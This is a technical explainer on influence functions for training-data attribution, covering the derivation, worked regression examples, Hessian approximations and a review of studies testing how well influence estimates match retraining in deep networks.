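Papers differ on the sign of influence scores. Koh and Liang define the score as the effect of adding weight to an example, so a negative score means that more weight lowers the test loss. Influence scores from here on follow their convention, with negative scores for helpful examples and positive scores for harmful ones. Leave-one-out effects have the opposite sign because they measure the effect of removing the example. Multiplying an influence score by $-1/n$ estimates the leave-one-out effect.

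For the five incomes of 20, 30, 30, 40 and 80 thousand, the model predicts 40 for everybody and the Hessian is 2. The query is a sixth person who earns 30. The query's gradient is 20, and the gradient for the person who earns 80 is −80. That person's influence score is therefore $-20\times\tfrac12\times(-80)=800$, and the positive sign means that this training example is harmful to the prediction for the query.

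| Person removed | Influence score | Estimated change in the query's loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 80 | 800 | −160 | −100 |
| Earns 20 | −400 | +80 | +125 |

Both estimates have the right sign but the wrong size, for two reasons. First, the formula underestimates how far the guess moves. Without the person who earns 80, it puts the new guess at 32 when the true one is 30. Second, it treats the query's loss as a straight line with a slope of 20, although the loss curve flattens as the guess approaches 30 and steepens as the guess moves away. When removal raises the loss, both errors make the estimated change too small. When removal lowers the loss, the second error makes the estimated change too large, and here it outweighs the first, so the formula overestimates the drop.

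The formula also shows why comparing images directly fails to find the harmful 7s in Koh and Liang's classifier of 1s and 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, a training image's score would depend on its pixel overlap with the test image. Because pixel values are never negative, every training 7 would then count as helpful for recognising a 7, and every 1 as harmful. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much changing the parameters in each direction would raise the loss on the other training images, which can reverse the sign. The training gradient is close to zero for images that the model already classifies with confidence, so leaving it out made many images with almost no effect look influential.

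### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a loss that can be differentiated twice. It also requires a unique minimum that training has reached, since otherwise the slope of the loss is not zero at the trained parameters. Finally, the Hessian must be positive definite, which means the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse. If it curves downwards, the inverse exists but moves the parameters the wrong way.

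Linear regression usually meets these conditions, as does logistic regression with some regularisation (a penalty on large parameters). Neural networks generally violate at least the last two. Koh and Liang addressed this by damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse Hessian would multiply the gradient by 1,000, but damping of 0.01 reduces the factor to 91. A curvature of −0.001 would reverse the gradient's sign in that direction, but the same damping raises the curvature to 0.009. The damped formula describes a slightly different loss, with an extra penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.

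If training stops before the parameters reach a minimum, resuming it would move them further, even with no change in the data. Koh and Liang show that this movement is approximately the same whichever example receives extra weight, so it doesn't affect the comparison between examples. The argument holds only if the parameters are already close to a minimum.

Losses with sharp corners need a different fix. A support vector machine classifier uses the hinge loss, which is zero for examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin and rises in a straight line for the rest. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so it doesn't show how close an example is to the corner. When Koh and Liang computed influence with this loss, they greatly overestimated the effects. They then kept the trained model but calculated influence with a smooth curve that closely follows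 the hinge. These estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining on the original loss, and a much smoother curve still gave 0.91. *Influential Instances* notes that the method does not apply to decision trees and random forests, which have no gradients.

### Where the estimate falls short

The three-point regression meets every assumption, so any error comes from the approximation. With squared error, the Hessian of the average loss is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times14=9.33$. The gradient for (3, 6) is $-2\times3\times1.071=-6.43$. The estimated change in $\theta$ from removing the point is $\tfrac13\times(-6.43)/9.33=-0.230$, which gives $\theta=1.413$. Retraining without the point gives $\theta=1.000$.

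| Point removed | Leverage | True $\theta$ | Estimated $\theta$ | Share of the change captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | 1.692 | 1.689 | 93% |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | 1.900 | 1.827 | 71% |
| (3, 6) | 0.64 | 1.000 | 1.413 | 36% |

The influence function omits the factor $1/(1-h_i)$ from the exact deletion formula, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. Its estimate is therefore exactly $1-h_i$ times the true change, and dividing by $1-h_i$ recovers the true change. Here, $-0.230/0.357=-0.643$.

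That factor is missing because the influence function uses the Hessian of the full dataset. Removing (3, 6) removes both its pull on the line and its contribution to the curvature. The sum $\sum x^2$ falls from 14 to 5, so the remaining points constrain the slope much less than the formula assumes. The estimate is therefore poor for (3, 6), the most influential point, though it is excellent for (1, 1), which has little influence. A badly fitted point with low leverage can be influential and still have an accurate estimate, so a large residual alone does not cause this problem.

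A Newton step avoids the error by recalculating the Hessian without the removed example. It approximates the remaining loss by a quadratic and moves to its lowest point. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the result is exact when the loss is quadratic, as in least squares. But a Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every removal, whereas an influence function uses the same one for all of them.

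Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, get most of the benefit more cheaply by dividing each example's influence by one minus its leverage. For logistic regression, leverage also depends on the predicted probability $\hat y$:

$$h_i=\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$$

This formula uses the Hessian of the summed loss, not the average loss. The factor $\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)$ is largest when the predicted probability $\hat y_i$ is 0.5 and close to zero when $\hat y_i$ is near 0 or 1, so even an unusual example has little leverage if its predicted probability is near either extreme.

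In least squares, the leverages add up to the number of parameters $p$, so the average over $n$ examples is $p/n$. The correction is therefore negligible for a model with ten parameters and a million examples, but essential when there are about as many parameters as examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins found this pattern in a classifier of film reviews, each described by 512 numbers. Ordinary influence estimates were accurate with many reviews and became worse as they reduced the training set, while the rescaled estimates stayed accurate. Strong regularisation also brought the ordinary and rescaled estimates closer together, because the penalty adds curvature that remains after an example is removed.

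They also added mislabelled images, one at a time, to the training data of a classifier that distinguishes trucks from cars. Influence functions tended to underestimate how much each image changed the model, and the rescaled version's estimates were much closer. This failure matters because finding bad data is one of the main uses of influence functions.

### Avoiding the Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. The logistic regression that Koh and Liang trained on images of handwritten digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has 61 million entries. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters would have a trillion. The time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of $p$.

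The influence formula never requires the inverse itself, only the product of the inverse and a vector. Koh and Liang calculate

$$s_{\text{test}}=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$$

once for each query. The score of any training example is then $-s_{\text{test}}\cdot\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, which takes one gradient and a sum of products. The expensive step is therefore the same whether the training set has a hundred candidates to score or a million.

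$s_{\text{test}}$ can be computed by multiplying the Hessian by vectors, which is much easier than writing the Hessian down. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Standard software can compute it for one training example in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

The method of conjugate gradients turns the inversion into a search for a minimum. The vector $t$ that minimises

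$$\tfrac12t^{\top}Ht-v^{\top}t$$

is the one where the slope $Ht-v$ is zero, so $t=H^{-1}v$. Each step of the search needs one product $Ht$, and the method chooses its directions so that a later step does not undo the progress of an earlier one. In exact arithmetic it finishes after at most $p$ steps, and in practice a good answer often takes far fewer. The drawback is that every step has to go through the whole training set.

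The second method, usually known as LiSSA, comes from work by Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016) on faster training. It starts with the vector $v$ and repeatedly applies

$$u_j=v+(I-H)\,u_{j-1}$$

If this converges, $u_j$ and $u_{j-1}$ become equal, so $Hu=v$ and $u=H^{-1}v$. With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $v=1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer, 2. The loss must first be scaled down so that no curvature exceeds 1, or the values may grow without limit.

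The recursion helps because each step can replace $H$ with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example, which equals $H$ on average. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps and averaged ten repetitions. The estimates remained accurate with these 50,000 random draws, fewer than the 55,000 images in the training set. A single repetition gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential images.

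The recursion converges slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. With a curvature of 0.01 instead of 0.5, it takes about 460 steps to come within 1% of the answer. Besides its mathematical use, damping shortens the calculation by raising the smallest curvatures.

### What Koh and Liang tested

Koh and Liang first compared the estimates with leave-one-out retraining. They trained a logistic regression to recognise the ten handwritten digits and picked a test image that it got wrong. They then removed the 500 training images with the largest influence scores one at a time, retraining after each removal and recording the change in the loss on that test image. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. This is close to an ideal case because the loss is convex, training reached the minimum, and there are seven times as many training images as parameters.

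The second model was a convolutional neural network, a type of network designed for images, with 2,616 parameters. They kept it small and used a tenth of the training images because they had to retrain it so often. After 500,000 training steps it had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they used damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

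That correlation is impressive for a model that breaks the assumptions, but the test conditions were favourable. After removing an image, Koh and Liang continued training from the already trained network for 30,000 steps, rather than training a new one from random parameters. This keeps the result near the original parameters, where the approximation is most likely to hold. The network was also tiny even by 2017 standards, and later tests on deeper networks gave much less consistent results.

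Finding mislabelled data requires less accurate estimates, because only the order of the examples matters. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or legitimate and flipped a random 10% of the labels. They then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence and correcting any wrong labels. Self-influence, $\mathcal I(z,z)$, estimates how much worse the model would do on an email if that email had not been in the training set. A wrongly labelled email tends to have a large self-influence because little else in the data supports its label.

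Over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, checking the emails with the largest self-influence found the errors and restored accuracy faster than checking those with the highest training loss, and much faster than checking at random. Older statistics help explain the advantage over training loss. In least squares, the size of a point's self-influence is proportional to $e_i^2h_i$, its squared residual times its leverage, and Cook's distance is proportional to $e_i^2h_i/(1-h_i)^2$. Because both include leverage, they can detect a point whose loss is deceptively small because it has pulled the model towards itself.

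In the experiment on domain mismatch, where the training data differ from the cases the model is later used on, the researchers trained a logistic regression on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had. The model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test data.

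Influence scores for a misclassified child revealed the cause of the error. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned to hospital pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed it away. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. The researchers had planted the fault themselves, and few faults would be so concentrated in four patients. Even so, the experiment shows that influence scores can trace a particular mistake to particular training records that someone can check, which inspecting coefficients cannot do.

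The same mathematics can estimate what happens when an example changes instead of disappearing. Replacing $z$ with an altered version $z'$ removes one pull and adds another, so the parameters move by approximately

$$-\frac1nH^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big)$$

Koh and Liang used this to attack an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. They looked for changes to a training image that would make the model misclassify a chosen test image, allowing only changes so small that rounding the pixel values for an ordinary image file would remove them. After retraining, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

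These results come from actual retraining, so they don't depend on the accuracy of the estimates. But Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of the network, which amounts to a logistic regression on 2,048 features. Single examples have unusually high leverage when there are more features than training images, and Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more data.

### Removing many examples at once

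The estimated effect of removing a group of training examples on a test prediction or test loss is the sum of the estimates for its members, so scoring a group requires no further computation with the Hessian. The true effects do not add up this way, and removing a quarter of the data is a much larger change than the infinitesimal reweighting that the estimate assumes. Koh and Liang left open the question of larger changes.

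Koh and colleagues tested influence functions with logistic regression on five datasets, covering hospital readmission, spam, images, and text about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they constructed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the test difficult, they used random groups as well as groups whose examples shared a feature value, formed a cluster, or all strongly influenced the same test point.

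The individual estimates were often far off, but they ranked the effects well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 between estimated and actual effects. The estimates usually had the right sign and were too small. They were not always too small for groups whose removal lowered the test loss, just as the estimate for the person who earns 80 was too large.

Natural groups gave similar results. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing one worker's sentences was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. The number of sentences a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence on test performance. In the data on chemicals and diseases, each group consisted of the examples labelled by one automatic rule. A rule's influence increased with the number of examples it labelled, but not with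 its accuracy.

Koh and colleagues could not explain why the rankings were good. They proved that the estimates must be too small in a few special cases, but they also built artificial datasets where influence functions gave the wrong sign for some groups' effects. Rubinstein and Hopkins convincingly explain the rankings by leverage. If most examples have similar leverage, influence functions underestimate their effects by a similar factor, which preserves the order, but the order can change when leverage varies between groups. In Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, groups chosen by different rules followed such different patterns that influence functions ranked them wrongly, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

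Repeated data cause an error that is harder to correct. Koh and colleagues show that when a group consists of $k$ copies of one example, the Newton step equals the influence estimate divided by $1-kh$. Suppose a least-squares model has twenty copies of an example, each with leverage $h = 0.045$. Their combined leverage is 0.9, so removing them all moves the model ten times as far as the summed influence scores predict. Correcting each copy separately would help little, because it only divides each estimate by 0.955. The theory behind the rescaled method assumes that different examples affect largely different directions in the parameters, but copies all affect the same direction.

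A second paper by Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, works out how fast the errors grow. Earlier guarantees assumed that the loss bends by at least some minimum amount everywhere. Logistic regression without regularisation breaks this assumption, because its curvature fades towards zero as the parameters grow. The new analysis requires enough curvature only near the end of the Newton step. For logistic regression on $n$ random examples with $d$ features, and with $d$ much smaller than $\sqrt n$, the typical errors in the parameters after removing one random example are, apart from logarithmic factors,

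$$\text{Newton step: }\frac{d}{n^2}\qquad\qquad\text{influence function: }\frac{d^{3/2}}{n^2}$$

The influence function's error is therefore larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or ten for a model with 100 features. Both errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows.

For large random groups, Rubinstein and Hopkins add a second correction, which multiplies the summed estimates by $n/(n-k)$ when $k$ examples are removed. Removing a random quarter of the data also removes about a quarter of the total curvature, so the model moves about a third further than it would if the curvature stayed the same. In tests on artificial data and film reviews, the estimates with both corrections were about as accurate as a full Newton step, and they can still be added up example by example. The proofs cover convex models, and the tests used logistic regression. For the film reviews, the logistic regression was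 on top of a language model whose parameters stayed fixed.

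## How well do influence estimates match retraining in deep networks?

Influence functions usually rank the effects of removing training data well in logistic regression, where the loss is convex. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and Koh and Liang's evidence for deep networks came from a single network with 2,616 parameters. Over the next few years, researchers who tested larger networks mostly found that influence estimates matched retraining poorly. They disagreed about the cause and about whether their way of retraining was a fair test.

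### Altering the test image

An early warning about influence scores came from changing the query rather than the training data. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took a network already trained to recognise ImageNet photographs and retrained only its last layer, on 1,000 photographs, to tell roses from sunflowers. They then altered test photographs imperceptibly and recalculated the influence scores.

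In the influence formula, only the gradient of the loss on the test image depends on that image. An attacker can therefore work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the influence scores of particular training images. Ghorbani and colleagues targeted the three most influential training images in this way, changing every pixel of the test image by the same small amount. Across 200 test photographs, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about the same strength changed the scores less, with a rank correlation of 0.8 between the old and new scores. For one photograph of a sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network's confidence in the sunflower label had increased.

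The influence estimates could still be right, because retraining might confirm both sets of scores if the network processes the two near-identical photographs differently. Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar point about methods that highlight parts of an image, and they attribute the problem to the network's sensitivity. Their set-up supports this reading, because training only the last layer amounts to logistic regression, which has a convex loss. The frozen layers must have turned two almost identical photographs into quite different inputs for that regression. The sensitivity is still a problem for users, because someone who wanted to hide the role of certain training images could lower their scores without changing the training data.

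### From 150 flowers to ImageNet

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) checked the estimates against the measured effects of removing training examples. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because they could use a network small enough that they could calculate its exact Hessian. Their basic network had one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) with five units. The query was the test flower with the highest loss, and they checked the top sixth of the training flowers.

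Estimates matched retraining much better with weight decay, a form of regularisation that adds the sum of the squared parameters, times a small constant, to the training loss. With weight decay, estimated and measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.508, and the Hessian had no inverse until Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001. The predicted parameter changes were also much further from the measured ones, probably because the loss was almost flat in some directions. In those directions, the formula predicts very large changes that limited further training would not produce.

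Influence estimates matched retraining less closely in larger networks. The correlation between the two fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width of the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50, and it also fell considerably when the network had eight layers. The approximate methods for multiplying by the inverse Hessian were not the main problem, since they gave correlations only slightly below those of the exact calculation, although the gap widened with depth.

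Basu and colleagues partly blamed curvature. The largest curvature of the loss rose with depth, and they argued that this makes a first-order approximation less accurate. But high curvature alone can't be the reason. Suppose we again fit the line $y=\theta x$ to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), but record $x$ in units ten times smaller, as 10, 20 and 30. The curvature rises from 9.33 to 933, yet the influence function still captures 93%, 71% and 36% of the true changes, as before. The approximation suffers when the curvature changes as the parameters move. Deep networks may have both high and changeable curvature, but the largest curvature at one setting of the parameters doesn't measure how much the curvature changes.

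Basu and colleagues then tested image networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The small convolutional network was Koh and Liang's, and LeNet has 44,000 parameters. The VGG and ResNet networks are much larger, and the numbers in their names give their depth in layers. For each network, the researchers chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

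| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
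| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The drop from the smallest network to the largest is clear, but the smaller differences are unreliable because each figure comes from one test image and 40 removals. With 40 items, two unrelated rankings have a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction about one time in twenty. Most of the MNIST figures for the VGG and ResNet networks are no higher than 0.3. The networks also differ in design, so the table cannot isolate the effect of depth.

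On CIFAR-10, influence estimates matched retraining better without weight decay for three of the five networks, and much better for ResNet-18. Basu and colleagues claimed only that weight decay matters for certain networks and datasets, and they suggested that each network might need a different amount. In the small convolutional network on MNIST, correlations began to fall once the weight-decay constant exceeded 0.01.

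The accuracy of the estimates depended as much on the test image as on the network. In that small network, trained with weight decay, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.92 for some test images to 0.38 for others. Accuracy also depended on the training images. The estimates were good for the 100 training images with the highest influence scores but considerably worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile. That is tolerable for someone who reads only the top of the list, but good estimates there do not show that the rest of the ranking is reliable.

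On CIFAR-100, the estimates for ResNet-18 were poor. The Spearman correlation over several test images together was 0.11, compared to 0.78 for the small network on MNIST. ResNet-18's estimates for removing groups of images were also poor. In preliminary tests, correlations for groups of different sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

### How to measure the true effect

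Basu and colleagues measured the true effects as Koh and Liang had, by deleting an example and continuing training from the trained parameters. On Iris, the original training took 60,000 steps and the continuation 7,500. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the table, the continuation was 6% as long as the original training.

Continued training takes much less compute than retraining from scratch, and Basu and colleagues offered some evidence that it is an adequate substitute. In their comparison, the two procedures produced similar parameters, and influence estimates correlated about equally well with the results of both.

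Influence estimates matched retraining poorly on ImageNet. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, on 1.2 million images. They picked two test photographs at random, one of a kit fox and one of a Gila monster. For each photograph, they removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time and continued training for two epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training time. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between the estimated and measured effects were below 0.15 for both photographs.

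To check the measurements, they continued training for two epochs without removing anything. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the loss on the kit fox fell by 0.679 from 2.634, and the loss on the Gila monster rose by 0.066 from 0.081. Removing one image in 1.2 million would probably have a far smaller effect than these changes. If the drift were the same in every run, it would add a constant to all the measured effects and leave a correlation unchanged, but the measured effects varied a great deal.

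Noise of this kind limits how well any method can score. If an estimate were perfect and the measurements contained independent noise, the expected Pearson correlation would be about

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{effect}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{effect}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. With noise seven times as large as the variation in the true effects, a perfect estimate would reach only 0.14. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence against influence functions, and Basu and colleagues themselves questioned whether removing single images could provide a reliable standard at that scale. They suggested removing groups instead.

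Looking at the images doesn't show whether the estimates are right either. Many of the top training images for the kit fox showed similar animals, such as red wolves and dingoes, but the list also included an iguana and an African elephant. The measurements are too noisy to tell whether the elephant is a mistake or affected the network in a way that people would not expect.

### Does depth make the estimates worse?

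In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size, so that one unusual set of starting parameters would not decide the result. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attributed their disagreement with Basu and colleagues to statistical rigour, since the earlier paper had reported no significance tests for the effect of size.

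The repetition is an improvement, but the new experiment differed from the old one. After each removal, Epifano and colleagues continued training only the last layer, and they calculated influence only for that layer's parameters. In their depth experiment, every layer had five units, so the last layer had the same number of parameters however many layers came before it. This test cannot detect errors that arise when all the layers change together, which are the errors one would expect depth to cause. They also tested the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, whereas Basu and colleagues had tested the most influential ones.

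Epifano and colleagues report in the text that the largest curvature grew with width and depth, as Basu and colleagues had found, but they report no difference in the caption to the relevant figure. If the text is right, curvature rose without making the estimates worse, which would count against the curvature explanation.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had already varied the size of a network trained on a tenth of MNIST, and also saw no strong relationship between depth and the discrepancy with retraining. In wider networks, the error from treating the model's response as linear shrank, consistent with earlier findings that wide networks behave more like linear models. This is hard to reconcile with the decline Basu and colleagues saw on Iris, although Bae and colleagues measured distances between the networks' outputs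 rather than correlations between effects.

A newer experiment supports Basu and colleagues' finding on depth. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. They drew 100 random subsets, each half of the training data, and trained 50 networks from scratch on every subset, for a total of 5,000 training runs per setting. They then calculated the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the effects predicted by summing influence scores and the average results of the retrained networks. Increasing the depth from one layer to four and then eight lowered this score for every version of the influence function they tried, including the one with the exact Hessian, but changing the width made little difference.

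| Study | Data | Retraining | Deeper networks | Wider networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Iris | Continued | Worse | Worse |
| Epifano and colleagues | Iris | Continued, last layer only, 50 repeats | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Bae and colleagues | A tenth of MNIST | From scratch and continued | No strong effect | Smaller straight-line error |
| Hong and colleagues | Small digit images | From scratch, 50 runs per subset | Worse | Little effect |

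Of the four experiments, Hong and colleagues' gives the strongest evidence on depth, because it includes every layer and averages over many runs. But all the networks in its depth comparison trained for 100 epochs, so the deeper ones may have been further from a minimum, and none used weight decay. The uncertainty was also largest for deep networks and short training. Depth probably harms the estimates in some settings, but nobody has shown this in general. The claim about width has less support than the claim about depth.

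The cause is even less certain. Hong and colleagues found that deeper networks had stronger interactions between the parameters of different layers, which hurts methods that treat each layer separately. But the score also fell with the exact Hessian, which includes those interactions, so ignoring them does not fully explain the drop. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) instead examines the curvature of the loss on validation examples, which developers hold back from training.

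### Is continued training a fair test?

Epifano and colleagues thought neither side had measured accuracy properly. After removing training data, they continued training and plotted the loss on the query. The loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they took as a sign that the network was leaving the minimum it had found. An influence function describes a small movement around that minimum, so it cannot predict where such a network will end up.

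They also objected to Spearman correlation. In one of their examples, the estimated effects closely followed the measured ones, while in another the sizes differed greatly, yet both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. This is a good reason to report more than one measure, but it does little to defend influence functions. It shows that Spearman correlation can be high even when the estimated sizes are wrong, whereas the complaint was that the correlations were too low. Pearson correlations were often low as well. On MNIST with weight decay, Basu and colleagues found 0.34 for VGG13 and 0.24 for ResNet-50 on the test image with the highest loss.

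Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with both kinds of retraining. They removed random images from a tenth of MNIST, one at a time, and either continued from the trained parameters or started again from the original starting point. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | Continued training | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.25 | 0.12 |
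| AlexNet | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| VGG13 | −0.51 | −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | −0.06 |

These figures are rough because they rest on 20 removals per network, and random images are a harder test than the most influential ones because most of them have very little effect. Even so, the estimates had almost no relation to the results of training from scratch. The two procedures were not interchangeable here, although Basu and colleagues had concluded from their own comparison that they were. Bae and colleagues also argued that earlier tests relied on strong regularisation and training to convergence, which artificially narrow the gap. If they are right, those tests made influence functions look more accurate than they would be in ordinary practice.

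Random variation between runs also complicates comparisons with models trained from scratch. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats that variation as part of what attribution should predict. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores themselves change when the training data come in a different order.

There is also a case for continued training as a standard in its own right. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider someone who has downloaded a finished model and cannot repeat its training. Retraining from scratch measures what an example contributed to the training process. Continued training measures how sensitive this particular model is to the example, which may be what the person wants to know. Wei and colleagues define the sensitivity to example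 $i$ as

$$a_i=\mathbb E\big[L(\text{query};\ \theta^{+}_{-i})-L(\text{query};\ \theta^{+})\big]$$

Here $\theta^{+}_{-i}$ denotes the parameters after further training without example $i$, and $\theta^{+}$ denotes the parameters after the same amount of further training on all the data. The subtraction removes the drift that Basu and colleagues saw on ImageNet, and averaging over different random orders of the data reduces the noise. The subtraction corrects the size of the effects but cannot change their ranking for a given query, so only the averaging can improve a rank correlation.

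Influence functions did not excel by this standard either. Wei and colleagues compared them, on tabular, image and text data, with simpler methods that compare gradients without using the Hessian. The simpler methods sometimes agreed well with the measured sensitivities at first, but less well as training went on. Influence functions agreed more steadily, but never as closely as the simpler methods did at their best.

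*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) argues that the influence of an example fades as training continues, even if nothing about the training is random. The evidence includes experiments with BERT, a language model, and with ResNets. A correlation measured after a short period of extra training may therefore not last through a longer one. The paper also reports that a few training steps on influential examples could correct a model's mistakes, so the scores can be useful over a few steps even if they fail over many.

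### What has held up

Later work still supports the main finding that influence estimates often match retraining poorly in large networks. Epifano and colleagues tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, repeating each experiment ten times, and found a significant correlation only for the small network on MNIST. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues cited four papers, including Basu and colleagues', as evidence that influence functions were inaccurate for modern networks.

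Epifano and colleagues nevertheless concluded that there was no evidence that the explanations were inaccurate, because the validation procedures were so flawed. That conclusion is too generous, since a flawed test cannot show that the estimates are right either, and results were worse when models were trained from scratch, which avoids the objection to continued training.

Later studies have also found that weight decay improves influence estimates, with exceptions. On Iris, Epifano and colleagues found better estimates with regularisation. The best in almost all cases came from Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single one, but that advantage disappeared in the larger networks. Bae and colleagues found that more weight decay reduced every part of the discrepancy they measured, and attributed this to the loss becoming closer to convex.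 The three CIFAR-10 networks that did better without weight decay show that it does not always help.

The dispute also showed that the word "accurate" is ambiguous. An estimate can differ from the result of retraining from scratch because it is a poor approximation, or because it is a good approximation of something else. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that researchers should distinguish the quantity they want from the approximation they use to estimate it. Bae and colleagues made this distinction in 2022, when they argued that influence functions closely approximate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the result of retraining.

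## What do influence functions measure instead, and which methods come closer to retraining?

Influence estimation and retraining differ in several ways at once, so a low correlation between their results doesn't show which difference caused it. Bae and colleagues (2022) went from one procedure to the other in five steps, changing one thing at a time and measuring how much the network's outputs changed. They call the first three differences "gaps" because each changes the quantity being estimated, and the last two "errors" because each makes the estimate less exact.

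### Five steps from retraining to an estimate

The five incomes of 20, 30, 30, 40 and 80 thousand can illustrate the steps. Suppose training stopped early, at a guess of 35 instead of 40, and we want to know the effect of removing the person who earns 80. Retraining from scratch on the other four incomes until the loss stops falling gives a guess of 30.

The warm-start gap depends on where retraining begins. An influence function describes small movements around the trained parameters, so it is closer to continued training than to training from scratch. This makes no difference for the incomes, because the loss has a single minimum, but it can make a large difference when there are several minima. For example, a model might have one parameter for the price of apples and another for the price of pears, and learn from one apple at 4 euros and one pear at 6. If we remove the pear, no example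 affects the pear price, so it stays at 0 when we train from zero and at 6 when we continue from the trained model.

The proximity gap comes from damping, which in effect adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta^s$ denotes the parameters at which training stopped. With $\lambda=0.4$, continued training on the four incomes ends at 31 instead of 30.

The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before it reaches a minimum. Further training on all five incomes would raise the guess from 35 to 40. Continued training without the highest earner therefore combines a rise of 5 from the extra training with a fall of 10 from the removal. Bae and colleagues eliminate the effect of the extra training by replacing the training loss with an objective that the current parameters already minimise. Removing the highest earner then moves the guess from 35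 to 26.

Linearisation error comes from assuming that the parameters keep moving at their initial rate as the example loses its weight, which gives 27.5 instead of 26. Solver error comes from approximate methods such as LiSSA, which a model with one parameter doesn't need.

| Procedure | New guess | Difference from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | 30 | – |
| Start from the trained model | 30 | Warm-start gap: 0 |
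| Add the damping penalty | 31 | Proximity gap: 1 |
| Use an objective that 35 already minimises | 26 | Non-convergence gap: 5 |
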